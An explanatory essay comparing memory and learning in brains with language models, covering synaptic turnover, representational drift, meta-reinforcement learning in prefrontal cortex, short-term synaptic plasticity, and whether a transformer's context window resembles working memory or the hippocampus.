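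The comparison ignores how often each connection works. A typical neuron fires less than once a second, and *More than MACs* (2025) uses an average of 0.7 spikes. The brain's synapses would then handle between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ spikes a second. A language model with 10¹² weights that uses all of them for every token, and produces 70 tokens a second, performs 7 × 10¹³ multiplications a second. It has at most a hundredth as many connections as the brain, yet it does as much work as the lower estimate. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce this figure.)

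Reuse also affects how much a connection can store. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so anything it learns about grammar at one point in a sentence is available at every other point. A synapse works in only one place, so the visual cortex needs separate cells to detect an edge in each part of the visual field, and many of its synapses store nearly the same thing. Counting them all as separate knowledge overstates how much the brain stores.

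Dendrites call for a correction in the opposite direction. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can trigger a local electrical response that the same inputs would not produce if they were spread out. A single neuron can therefore detect combinations of inputs that would take several artificial units to detect. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The brain may not use all this complexity for learning, but the result means that one synapse can't simply be counted as one weight.

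Nobody knows the size of these corrections, so we can't infer much from the ratio about how capable a model of a given size can be. The models that Sutskever says outperform the average person have only a small fraction as many connections as the brain, so their skills evidently don't require matching the brain's synapse count.

### How long a connection lasts

Because the brain keeps rewiring itself, the question for memory is whether enough connections survive to hold what a person learned years ago.

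Many synapses in the neocortex seem to survive. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, photographed spines in mouse cortex for months. Mice trained to run on an accelerating rod grew extra spines within two days, but lost more than three-quarters of them within two weeks. The share of new spines that had formed in the first two days and persisted predicted how well a mouse ran very closely, while the total number grown by day seven did not predict it.

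Older spines were much more stable, and about 86% of those in adult mice were still there five months later. From the rate of loss, Yang and colleagues estimated an average lifetime of about 90 months for most adult spines. A mouse lives for about 36 months, so roughly two-thirds of those spines would outlast it. These lifetimes are extrapolations, and the evidence for new spines is thinner. The team saw only 2 of 42 new spines in one area and 2 of 50 in another survive for three to five months. They estimate that two days of learning produces lifelong changes in about 0.04% of a mouse's cortical spines, or around two million connections.

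Dendritic spines in the hippocampus seem to be much less permanent than those in the neocortex. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, tracked hippocampal spines for up to 14 weeks. These spines are so crowded that a microscope can merge neighbors into one spot, which seems to persist until every spine in it has gone. After they corrected for this, the data best fitted a single population with an average lifetime of about ten days. At that rate, only 5% of connections remain after a month. This turnover time matches the three to four weeks for which mice depend on the hippocampus for a new memory. When they applied the same analysis to older data from the neocortex, about 60% of spines still appeared to be permanent.

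The two studies examined different regions, so they don't conflict, but researchers disagree about the hippocampus itself. Other studies found much greater stability there, and repeated anesthesia may have affected some of the results. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* reports that super-resolution imaging, which separates crowded spines better, showed about 40% turnover in four days. In *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, Rais and Wiegert (2026) avoided anesthesia by recording from awake mice over 16 days. Spines that responded to stimulation of their input neurons were larger than unresponsive ones and tended to last longer. But most of them responded in only one of the five sessions, while each dendrite's total response remained steady.

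A stable memory may not need stable individual synapses, at least in the hippocampus. Yang and colleagues trained mice at one month old. The mice still had the skill at four months, after losing about 30% of the spines they had when training began. Deleting 30% of the weights in an artificial network usually does serious harm, unless engineers choose the least important weights or train the network again afterward. The brain may keep the important spines, or it may have enough redundancy to lose some of them.

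### When responses shift but behavior does not

Neural activity can also change while an animal keeps doing the same thing. Laura Driscoll and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze until they made almost no mistakes, then recorded neurons in the parietal cortex over the following weeks. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* summarizes the result as a gradual change in the maze locations where individual neurons were most active. A program trained to read the mouse's position from one day's activity did worse and worse on later days. This change is called representational drift, and a language model with frozen weights has no equivalent.

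Some of the drift may not come from changes in the brain's wiring. Running speed and alertness both affect neural responses, and *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues that gradual changes in an animal's behavior can look like drift. The July 2026 paper on perceptual sampling attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in what they see. Neither explanation seems sufficient. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, neurons responded steadily to simple striped patterns over many weeks, while many of the same neurons drifted in their responses to a natural movie. Failing equipment or sick cells should have affected the responses to both, and eye movements and arousal did not explain the difference.

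A brain area can get a steady answer from drifting signals. Suppose it adds the activity of two neurons that fire at 3 and 1. If they later fire at 1 and 3, the sum is still 4. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* tested this idea on recordings from the parietal cortex. The drift tended to avoid the directions that matter for the task, but not completely, so a fixed readout would slowly get worse. According to the paper's calculations, modest, continuing adjustments to the receiving synapses would be enough to keep up, and a simple local learning rule could make them.

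If so, the brain has to keep learning just to preserve what it already knows. Researchers disagree about whether drift is useful or a flaw that the brain compensates for. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reviews proposals that drift helps the brain keep learning, or that it marks memories with when they formed. Artificial networks also drift if training continues. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* compared several ways of adding noise to networks during continued training. Dropout, which switches off random units at each step, produced drift much like that in mouse visual cortex, and the paper suggests that the brain may have a similar source of noise.

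## Can brains learn without changing their synapses?

A network with fixed connections can adapt to new information if some of its connections form loops. Activity from one moment then feeds into the next, so recent experience affects the network's current response. The cortex is full of such loops, and neuroscientists found early evidence in working memory that the brain uses them to hold information.

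In the 1980s, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic showed monkeys a flash of light and made them wait several seconds before looking at where it had been. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports planning and working memory, kept firing throughout the wait, and different neurons fired most for different places. Animals tend to fail such tasks when a distraction or an overlong wait interrupts this firing, according to *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*.

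A single unit connected to itself can keep firing after the flash ends. Suppose that at each step the unit doubles its last activity and passes the result through tanh, a function that keeps values between −1 and 1. If the flash pushes the activity to 0.5, it climbs to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 and settles near 0.96. A push to 0.8 ends at the same value, and a push to −0.5 ends at −0.96. The unit's activity therefore records which way the flash pushed it, although its connection weight of 2 never changes. If a distraction knocks the activity down from 0.96 to 0.3, it climbs back, and neuroscientists call such a resting point an attractor.

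A loop can also learn. Let a unit's activity, v, represent its estimate of how often a lever pays out. After each pull, the unit keeps 0.7 of its old activity and adds 0.3 of the reward r, which is 1 for a payout and 0 otherwise:

v (new) = 0.7 × v + 0.3 × r

If the estimate starts at 0.5, two payouts followed by a failure move it to 0.65, 0.76 and then 0.53. The formula is the same as v + 0.3 × (r − v), so the unit corrects 30% of its error each time, much as the gradient rule corrects a weight. The two connection weights, 0.7 and 0.3, define the learning rule, and the unit's activity stores what it has learned. This doesn't explain how a network acquires useful values for those weights.

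### A slow learner that produces a fast one

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, showed that slow training by reward can supply them. They trained a recurrent network, meaning one with loops, on a long series of "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. In each problem, the network chose repeatedly between two levers with different chances of paying out, and it received its last action and reward as inputs. The chances changed with every problem, so the weights could not store which lever was better.

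The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both levers, gradually settled on the better one, and lost about as little reward as standard algorithms designed for the task. In this arrangement, called meta-reinforcement learning, a slow procedure that changes the weights produces a faster one that runs in the network's activity.

The fast procedure can suit its environment better than the slow one that created it. A network trained on two levers whose chances of paying out always added up to 100% found the better lever sooner, because a failure on one lever was also evidence for the other. In another simulation, payouts alternated between stable and changeable periods. The network learned faster in the changeable periods, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payouts were. Its learning rates on the task were thousands of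 times larger than the rate of 0.00005 that the researchers had used to adjust its weights.

In the standard theory, animals learn from reward because dopamine strengthens or weakens synapses. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent choices and rewards and update the value of each option from trial to trial. Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex runs its own learning procedure, and that dopamine slowly trains it to do so by adjusting synapses there and in the deeper areas connected to it.

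This accounts for some results that are hard to explain with the standard theory. In one experiment, monkeys looked at targets on the left or right, and only one side earned them juice at any time. When the rewarded side switched, a single surprising outcome on one side changed the dopamine response to the other side as well. The simulated network showed the same effect, because its activity represented the rule that exactly one side is rewarded at a time.

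The proposal also offers another possible explanation for dopamine experiments that look like direct evidence of synaptic learning. Rats come to avoid a lever if experimenters suppress dopamine whenever the lever delivers food. Wang and colleagues reproduced this effect in a network with frozen weights by altering the reward signal it received as an input. Because the weights were frozen, the change in preference occurred entirely in the network's activity.

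Their simulation of an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow was less reliable. Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, for six trials, and then replaced both objects. After long practice, the monkeys chose correctly from the second trial with each new pair. Networks also learned to do this with images, but only 14 of 50 reached top performance, and the published learning curves average those 14. Overall, the simulations aimed to match the general pattern of known findings, so they show that the theory is possible but leave open whether the prefrontal cortex works this way.

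### Blocking plasticity in mice

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest biological test. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Thirsty mice chose between left and right water spouts. On each trial, the two spouts' chances of gaining a reward were either 60% and 10% or 52.5% and 17.5%. Every 60 to 80 trials, the chances changed without warning. An uncollected reward stayed in its spout until the mouse chose that side.

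After about three weeks of preparatory training, the mice practiced for many daily sessions and gradually learned to favor the side where they had been rewarded more often in recent trials. Within a session they learned which side was currently better, and across sessions they learned how to work that out from their recent rewards.

To separate the two, the team used a light-activated protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need for lasting strengthening. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier changes intact. In five mice, the researchers shone light into the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive sessions. Five littermates received the same light without the inhibitor. The groups did equally well for five sessions, then the treated mice fell behind and stayed behind. Their neurons fired normally, so general damage is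 an unlikely explanation.

The team then trained another five mice to expert level with the inhibitor off, and afterward turned it on in every other session. The inhibitor made no detectable difference to how well these experts followed the changing rewards, although it blocked the same form of plasticity that beginners had needed.

Expert performance did depend on the area's activity. In a separate group of mice, the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13% of trials by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light. On those trials, the mice largely stopped using their reward history and relied instead on a habitual preference for one side.

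These results match the theory well, though not completely. The team also trained small recurrent networks on the task, changing their weights only at the end of each 500-trial session. The networks learned to track the rewards within a session through their activity. Unlike the mice, they also learned to exploit the rewards waiting at neglected spouts. The signal for the difference in value between the two sides grew stronger with training in the networks but not in the mice, where two other value signals grew stronger.

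Another result complicates the idea that the learned values are stored in the area's own activity. Silencing the area for nearly the whole interval between choices should have erased anything held only in that activity, yet it affected only the next choice. On later trials the mice largely went back to using their reward history, so some record of past rewards must have survived, either in other brain areas or in the synapses of the silenced one. Hattori and colleagues favor the explanation that a network of areas stores the values, with some areas storing them more stably than others.

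The 2023 review *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* presents the study as evidence that learning within a session relies on recurrent dynamics in the orbitofrontal cortex. That claim goes somewhat beyond the data. The experiment showed that the area's activity was necessary and that one kind of plasticity was not, in a group of five mice, where a small effect could go unnoticed.

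### Weights made of activity

Wang's network needed long training to acquire its fast learning procedure. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2026) shows how to build a chosen procedure into a network with fixed synapses. One group of neurons stores "virtual weights" in its firing rates, which control how strongly other neurons respond to their inputs.

In the new scheme, the unit with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, inputs of 2 and 1, and a correct answer of 2 stores its weights as firing rates. One fixed network multiplies these rates by the inputs and produces 1.2. Another fixed network receives the error of 0.8 and calculates the usual corrections of 0.16 and 0.08. The firing rates then rise to 0.66 and 0.28, which completes a step of gradient descent without changing any synapse.

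This requires neurons that can multiply two signals, which an ordinary artificial unit cannot do. Many large neurons in the cortex receive sensory signals near the cell body and signals from higher areas on their upper dendrites. The signals from higher areas can amplify the neuron's response to the sensory ones, an effect called gain modulation. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer use its context, also multiplies signals together, and Capone and Falorsi suggest that this multiplication may be what makes in-context learning possible in both brains and transformers.

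They trained the fixed networks to imitate a standard learning algorithm and then tested them on new problems. In a bandit task with ten levers, the even-numbered levers paid out 95% of the time during training, and the odd-numbered ones during the test. The networks with gain modulation found the right levers about as efficiently as the algorithm they had copied. Networks without it failed to adapt to the reversal. The method also let a simulated four-legged robot reach new target locations, but the researchers had already trained it to walk in four directions, so the network only had to choose among them.

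Virtual weights would make credit assignment easier because a firing rate, unlike the strength of a synapse, can be transmitted to any neuron that needs it. But the brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, so if each neuron's firing rate replaced one weight, firing rates could replace at most a thousandth of the weights. Virtual weights are more plausible as a few adjustable settings on top of a large body of fixed skill. They also remain a proposal, since nobody has found them in an animal. Capone and Falorsi simulated a maze task in which learning by synapses and learning by activity leave different patterns in the neurons, which experimenters could look for.

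### A memory held by tired and primed synapses

*Synaptic theory of working memory*, a 2008 paper in *Science* by Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks, describes a mechanism that falls between activity and lasting synaptic change. It builds on two well-established effects of firing. In facilitation, a spike leaves calcium in the sending end of the synapse, which makes the next spike release more transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. In depression, each spike uses up some of the transmitter, which weakens the next signal until the supply recovers.

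The model uses two variables for each synapse. The fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases is u, and the fraction of the full supply that is currently available is x. The strength of the synapse is proportional to u × x. If the sending neuron fires at rate r,

du/dt = (U − u)/τF + U × (1 − u) × r

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τD − u × x × r

In each equation, the first term returns the variable to its resting value (U for u, 1 for x), and the second gives the effect of firing. The time constants τF and τD set the speed of recovery. In the prefrontal cortex, facilitation can fade much more slowly than depression, and the model uses τF = 1.5 seconds, τD = 0.2 seconds and U = 0.2.

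Suppose a neuron fires steadily at 10 spikes a second. Setting both equations to zero gives a u of 0.8 and an x of about 0.38. When the firing stops, r becomes zero, and the variables recover as

u = 0.2 + 0.6 × e^(−t/1.5)

x = 1 − 0.62 × e^(−t/0.2)

| Seconds after firing stops | u | x | Strength (u × x) | Compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 2.8 times |
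| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.1 times |

The synapse is strongest about half a second after the neuron falls silent, when it has replenished its transmitter but kept most of its facilitation. For a second or two, the neurons that represent the remembered item are unusually strongly connected to one another but fire no more than usual. If a weak signal then reaches the whole network, only those neurons respond with a burst, which reveals the memory and renews the facilitation. Regular bursts can maintain the memory indefinitely. With stronger background input, the same network switches to persistent firing. *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* (Taher, Torcini and Olmi, 2020) reports both modes in a version of the model for large populations of neurons.

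In this theory the synapses do change, but they return to their earlier strength within seconds, and the change depends only on the sending neuron. The synapses store information in the connections, as in-weights learning does, but only briefly, as in in-context learning. Engineers would call u and x fast weights.

### Silent storage and persistent firing

A silent memory has to be read out before it can be used. Masse, Freedman and colleagues (2019) tested the limits of silent storage by training recurrent networks with changing synapses of this kind on several working-memory tasks. In the simplest, the network saw a pattern moving in one direction and, after a delay, judged whether a second pattern moved the same way. In a harder version, it judged whether the second direction was the first one rotated by 90 degrees. The networks had no built-in persistent firing, so any that appeared came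 from training.

The networks could hold a direction in their synapses alone if the delay was short. Tasks that required them to transform the information produced persistent firing, and tasks that required more transformation produced more of it. This could explain why laboratories using different tasks have found different amounts of persistent firing.

Animal recordings support part of this account. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, trained a monkey to remember an object for one to four seconds and recorded from its prefrontal cortex with 256 electrodes. The monkey chose correctly about 99% of the time. But a program that read the remembered object from the neurons' firing worked well for only about a second after the object disappeared, and then its accuracy fell toward chance.

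The team compared the recordings with about 2,000 trained networks. In networks with fixed synapses, firing identified the object throughout the delay. In networks with short-term plasticity, this signal faded, as it did in the monkey, but the simulated synapses still identified the object. These networks also kept working after the researchers deleted up to half of their synapses, whereas simple networks with fixed synapses failed after losing 10% to 20%. However, the study used only one monkey and measured synapses only in the models. The memory may also have persisted in the firing of neurons that the 256 electrodes missed.

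The evidence from people has a similar weakness. In the experiments reported in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), brain signals related to a remembered target came and went during the delay. When people had not consciously seen the target, the signals vanished after about a second, but people could still locate it better than chance. Other researchers made hidden memories readable again with a magnetic pulse to the head or an irrelevant flash, as Mongillo's model would predict. In 2021 João Barbosa and colleagues reanalyzed data from the flash experiments and found that a more sensitive analysis could read the supposedly silent memories without any flash.

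Larger recordings have weakened both the view that the brain holds a memory only through persistent firing and the view that it does so only through silent storage in synapses. In a 2024 study, Matthew Panichello and colleagues recorded many prefrontal neurons at once in monkeys and found that, on single trials, the firing alternated between periods when it carried the memory and periods when it did not. During the gaps, coordination between neurons still carried information about the remembered item, which suggests that the synapses held some of it. Older studies averaged over many trials, which would have made this intermittent firing look steady. However, recordings from single neurons in human patients have found cells that keep firing while a person remembers a particular picture. One proposed compromise is that persistent firing holds the item a person is attending to, and silent storage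 holds the others.

### Can any experiment rule out fast synaptic change?

No experiment has shown an animal learning while all its synapses stayed the same. Hattori and colleagues blocked one form of plasticity in one area, and they point out that short-term changes at the sending end of the synapse, which Mongillo's model relies on, do not need the enzyme they inhibited. Synapses elsewhere could still change, including those in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. Some plasticity may also be fast and associative, meaning that it can store a new pairing, such as a name with a face. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, argue that facilitation cannot do this because it does not depend on the receiving neuron, and they propose a rapid Hebbian change instead.

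At least seven seconds separated each choice in the mouse task from the next opportunity to choose. With a time constant of 1.5 seconds, less than 1% of the facilitation from one choice would remain after that delay, so facilitation could store a spout's value between trials only if bursts kept renewing it. A slower, related process called augmentation, which fades over ten seconds or more, would retain at least half. Augmentation is therefore a better candidate. However, the mice combined rewards from several past trials, and even augmentation would have mostly faded after half a minute.

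A more direct test would remove short-term plasticity from animals that already know the task. In 2016 Skyler Jackman, Wade Regehr and colleagues found that several kinds of synapse in mice lose facilitation without the protein synaptotagmin 7, although they still respond normally to a first spike. Experimenters could remove this protein from the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice. If the mice kept tracking the rewards, facilitation there would be unnecessary, and the case for learning through activity would be stronger. If they stopped while their neurons fired normally, that would count against the view that the area learns through its activity alone. Researchers could also briefly silence every area that tracks value. If the mice still remembered which spout had been giving rewards, the memory could not have been in the activity.

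## Which kind of human memory does the context window resemble?

A language model's weights stay fixed during a session, so there is no need to block plasticity to test whether it can learn without changing its connections. Anything it picks up from a conversation affects later answers through the keys and values it saves for each token. It is less clear which kind of human memory these saved activations resemble. Engineers usually compare them to working memory, while several neuroscientists compare them to the hippocampus.

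### A year-old memory and an open book

Karpathy compares the context window to working memory in his interview with Patel. He likens the knowledge in a model's weights to what a person remembers of something they read a year ago, and text in the context window to what the person has in mind right now. His example is a book by the biochemist Nick Lane. A model asked what happens in the book often gives a roughly correct answer, but its answers get much better if the user pastes in the full chapter.

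Patel quantified this contrast for Llama 3, calculating about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of pretraining text and 320 kilobytes of saved activations for each token in the context window. The second figure follows from the model's 80 layers, each of which saves 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. That makes 163,840 numbers per token, at two bytes each.

On average, then, the weights have room for about 700 bits per 10,000-token chapter, enough to spell out a sentence of about 15 words. In the context window, the same chapter takes up 3.3 gigabytes. That is 35 million times as much storage, but only a few hundred times as much information. The amount stored in the weights varies widely around the average, because pretraining repeats some facts far more often than others.

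The calculation explains why a model does better with a chapter pasted into the context window than with one it saw in pretraining. It doesn't show that the window resembles working memory in particular, because a person's hippocampal memory of this morning is also much sharper than their memory of a book they read last year.

The context window can hold far more than human working memory, which weakens the comparison between them. According to a widely cited estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind. They can remember more by grouping items, as when the letters F, B, I, C, I and A become FBI and CIA. A million-token window can hold several novels, and the model needs no grouping or rehearsal to keep them there.

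People also forget exact wording quickly. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and tested their memory of one sentence. When about 27 seconds of the passage had followed that sentence, they still noticed changes to its meaning but mostly missed changes to its wording. A language model can usually repeat word for word a sentence from 100,000 tokens earlier.

A closer comparison might be a person with a book open on the desk. But the person has to find the right page, while a transformer can compare the current token with every earlier one at once. The transformer also keeps the results of processing the text along with the words.

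Models do have practical limits. Russin and colleagues cite research in which transformers trained on human working-memory tasks behaved as if their capacity were limited, although their design imposed no limit. But these limits come from how well a model uses the text in its window. The text itself remains available, whereas a person who forgets a digit of a phone number cannot look it up again in memory.

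### Attention as recall

The argument that the context window resembles the hippocampus starts from how a transformer retrieves information. For each new token, a layer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens. It multiplies the numbers in the query by the corresponding numbers in each key and adds up the results to get a match score for each earlier token. Softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%, so scores of 3 and 1 become 88% and 12%. The layer returns a blend of the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. This process, called attention, resembles remembering by association, in which a cue brings back whatever is linked to it.

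*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), by James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens, describes the resemblance mathematically. It starts from a model of the hippocampus and neighboring areas that stores each experience by strengthening connections between a code for the animal's position and what it sensed there. The researchers showed that retrieving a memory in this model is the same calculation as attention without the softmax step.

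The researchers built a transformer whose keys and queries came from position and whose values came from the senses. Each movement updated the position code. Suppose an animal starts beside a tree and takes one step north, one east, one south and one west. If the updates are correct, the position code returns to its starting value. Used as a query, that code matches the key saved at the start and retrieves the memory of the tree. After training, some of the transformer's units responded to places much as grid cells and place cells do.

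Quanta Magazine (2022) reported this as a finding that the hippocampus is a transformer "in disguise". In the article, Whittington makes a narrower claim about "these models of the brain". The equivalence is between two mathematical models, so it applies to the hippocampus only to the extent that the model of the hippocampus is right. Language models also lack the feature that produced the grid-like units, a position updated by movement. They track a token's place in a line of text.

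### Recalling a list in order

Whittington and colleagues had to modify a transformer to get their result. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, looked for signs of human-like recall in ordinary language models. They concentrated on induction heads. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry out attention separately. An induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If the text contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", an induction head raises the probability of "table".

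Psychologists study a similar kind of recall by having people read a list of words and then name as many as they can in any order. After naming one word, people tend to name another that was near it on the list, more often one that came after it than before it.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a slowly changing mental context. When a person studies a word, the model updates the context as

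new context = ρ × old context + β × word

Here β sets how strongly the new word enters, and ρ shrinks the old context to keep the total size constant. With β at 0.7, ρ is about 0.71. By the time "water" appears, the context contains "table" at a strength of 0.70, "cat" at 0.50 and "light" at 0.36, and the model links "water" to that mixture. If the person later recalls "cat", "cat" enters the context again. The best match is "table", whose stored mixture contains "cat" at 0.70, followed by "water" at 0.50. "Light" gets no support from this source, because its stored context dates from before "cat" appeared. (People do sometimes jump backward, which the model explains by having a recalled word also bring back the context in which it was studied.)

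Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 language models a random string of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to tokens at different distances from the current token's earlier occurrence. Many induction heads showed the pattern seen in human recall, favoring nearby tokens over distant ones and later tokens over earlier ones. For the 20 best induction heads, the fitted CMR curve had an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The fitted values of β fell in a range similar to those from human recall.

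They then removed the 10% of heads that best fit CMR and tested the models on ordinary text. They measured how much a model gains from context by how much better it predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Most models gained less after this removal than after the removal of the same number of random heads. The researchers caution that other heads can take over when some are missing, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human recall. The second caution is important because induction heads already had a known role in in-context learning.

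The shared bias toward what came next may also have a simple cause. Order is informative in the sequences both systems process, and looking at what followed last time helps a network predict the next token. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that induction heads and people retrieve by association and favor the same neighbors, but much weaker evidence that they use the same mechanism.

The same paper suggests a link to the "lost in the middle" effect. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models of the time used information at the beginning and end of a long context better than information in the middle. People also remember the first and last items of a list best. But people seem to remember the first items partly because they have more time to rehearse them, and rehearsal has no counterpart in a transformer.

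### Fast and slow learners in one machine

James McClelland, a founder of complementary learning systems theory, compares the whole system and not just retrieval. In *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, he argued that today's AI systems have complementary learning systems "in a sense". The talk connects brains and transformers through the modern Hopfield network, a memory model that restores a whole pattern from part of it, much as a smell can bring back a scene. One step of this process uses the same formula as attention.

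*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* develops the parallel with an imaginary person named Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. Alice's memory store supplies relevant notes, such as that Alice is hungry and likes apples, and a language model uses them to predict what Alice does next. If the notes also include a friend's request to save the apple, the prediction changes from the apple to the banana. The notes don't need to include the fact that plates are inedible, because the model's weights already contain it.

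In this detailed version, the hippocampus corresponds to the memory store outside the context window, and the window corresponds to what the paper calls the global workspace, a pattern of activity spread across the cortex. So although the paper likens in-context learning to the hippocampus in general terms, its example puts the window closer to working memory. The example also fits products such as Claude that keep notes outside the model. The paper offers this comparison as part of a theory of social norms and does not test it.

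| | Context window | Working memory | Hippocampal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to about a million tokens | About four items | Many thousands of episodes |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends or the software shortens the text | Seconds without rehearsal | Days to years |
| Accuracy | Exact wording available | Exact for the few items held | Mostly the gist, with errors |
| Where the information sits | Saved activations | Firing and brief changes in synapses | Lasting changes in synapses |
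| Effect on slow learning | None in ordinary use | Can reduce it | Replay helps to train the neocortex |

The context window resembles the hippocampus in how much it can hold and in what a cue can retrieve from it, but like working memory, it keeps no trace of its contents once it is cleared.

### Practice in blocks and in mixed order

The bottom row of the table draws on experiments by Russin and colleagues, who compared how people and networks learn rather than how they store information. People learn some things better when practice groups similar items in blocks, and others when the items are mixed. Psychologists often explain this with two separate learning systems, one that works out explicit rules and one that adjusts gradually. Russin and colleagues tested whether a single network could produce both patterns.

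The experiment adapted a task in which people sort lines that vary in length and angle. Each feature has eight values, which gives 64 possible items. In the rule-like version, one feature decides the category, so that short lines belong to A and long ones to B. In the rotated version, the boundary runs diagonally, so no short rule about length or angle alone gives the category. Each network received 16 items from each category as examples and was then tested on the other 32. In the blocked order, all the A items came before all the B items, and in the interleaved order they were shuffled.

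In the human study, people learned the rule-like categories better in blocks, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the rotated categories better in mixed order, by 0.33. Some of the networks started from random weights and could learn only by gradient descent. Others had already been trained on rule-like sorting tasks and could also learn in context.

| Learner | Rule-like categories | Rotated categories |
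|---|---|---|
| People | Better in blocks | Better in mixed order |
| Network that learns only by changing its weights | Better in mixed order | Better in mixed order |
| Network that learns only in context, with frozen weights | Better in blocks | Poor |
| Network that learns both ways | Better in blocks at first | Better in mixed order |

The network that could learn only by changing its weights did badly when the items came in blocks, because of catastrophic forgetting: its accuracy on the A items collapsed while it trained on the B items. The network that could also learn in context mostly avoided this on rule-like tasks. It got nearly every answer right from the examples in its context, which left almost no error for gradient descent to correct, so its weights hardly changed. On rotated tasks, its in-context guesses were poor, so the errors caused large weight changes and the forgetting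 returned.

A second task tested whether learners could combine what they knew. People learned where colored animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, where color set one coordinate and species the other. They saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the remaining 16. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people did so, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice. Networks that learned only by changing their weights could memorize the nine examples but failed on new combinations, while networks that could learn in context were almost perfect after blocked examples.

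Without special training on such tasks, the large language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also handled new combinations well, did better with blocked examples, and did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid. Smaller networks that could learn both ways did better on the rotated grid with mixed practice than with blocked practice. Nobody had tested people on the rotated grid, so this result is a prediction about them.

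The last experiment tested how well learning lasts. The researchers made some of the examples in the context unavailable at random, to mimic a person whose working memory is busy with something else. Networks with access to fewer examples learned more slowly and made more errors. But the errors produced larger changes in their weights, and these networks later did better on a test with no examples in the context. Similarly, people learn simple associations faster when they can hold them in working memory, but remember them less well afterward. Scalp recordings also show smaller error signals in the brain when the load on working memory is low.

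This is the best evidence for comparing the context window to working memory, since one mechanism reproduces several human results. But the networks preferred blocks because the researchers had trained them on blocked tasks, and the preference changed when the training did. In people, the preference could instead come from the small capacity of working memory, a limit transformers don't have. Russin and colleagues suspect that both experience and brain structure contribute. Language models may have picked up the preference from human writing, where related points tend to appear together.

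The trade-off also depends on weights that can still change. A deployed language model has the flexible kind of learning but not the lasting kind, so making mistakes during a session doesn't improve its memory the way struggling through a lesson can improve a person's.

### When activations act as weights

Russin and colleagues treat learning in weights and learning in activations as two different processes. For one family of transformers, the difference is partly a matter of how we write the equations. If we leave out the softmax step, attention multiplies each earlier token's value by its match score and adds up the results. With keys k₁ and k₂, values v₁ and v₂, and a query q, the output is

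y = (k₁ · q) × v₁ + (k₂ · q) × v₂

We can rearrange this as

y = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ) × q = W × q

The term v₁k₁ᵀ is an outer product, a table in which each entry is one number from the value multiplied by one number from the key. The sum of these tables, W, is a weight matrix like any other in a neural network. Each new token changes it by

ΔW = v × kᵀ

Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (2, 1), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3). For the query (1, 0.5), the match scores are 1 and 0.5, so the output is 1 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (2, 2.5). The two tokens' keys and values can also be combined into a matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Multiplying W by the query gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, the same output.

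Each entry of W grows by the product of the activity at its two ends, which is Hebb's rule with a learning rate of 1. This update avoids the runaway growth of the simple Hebbian rule because the value comes from the rest of the network, not from W.

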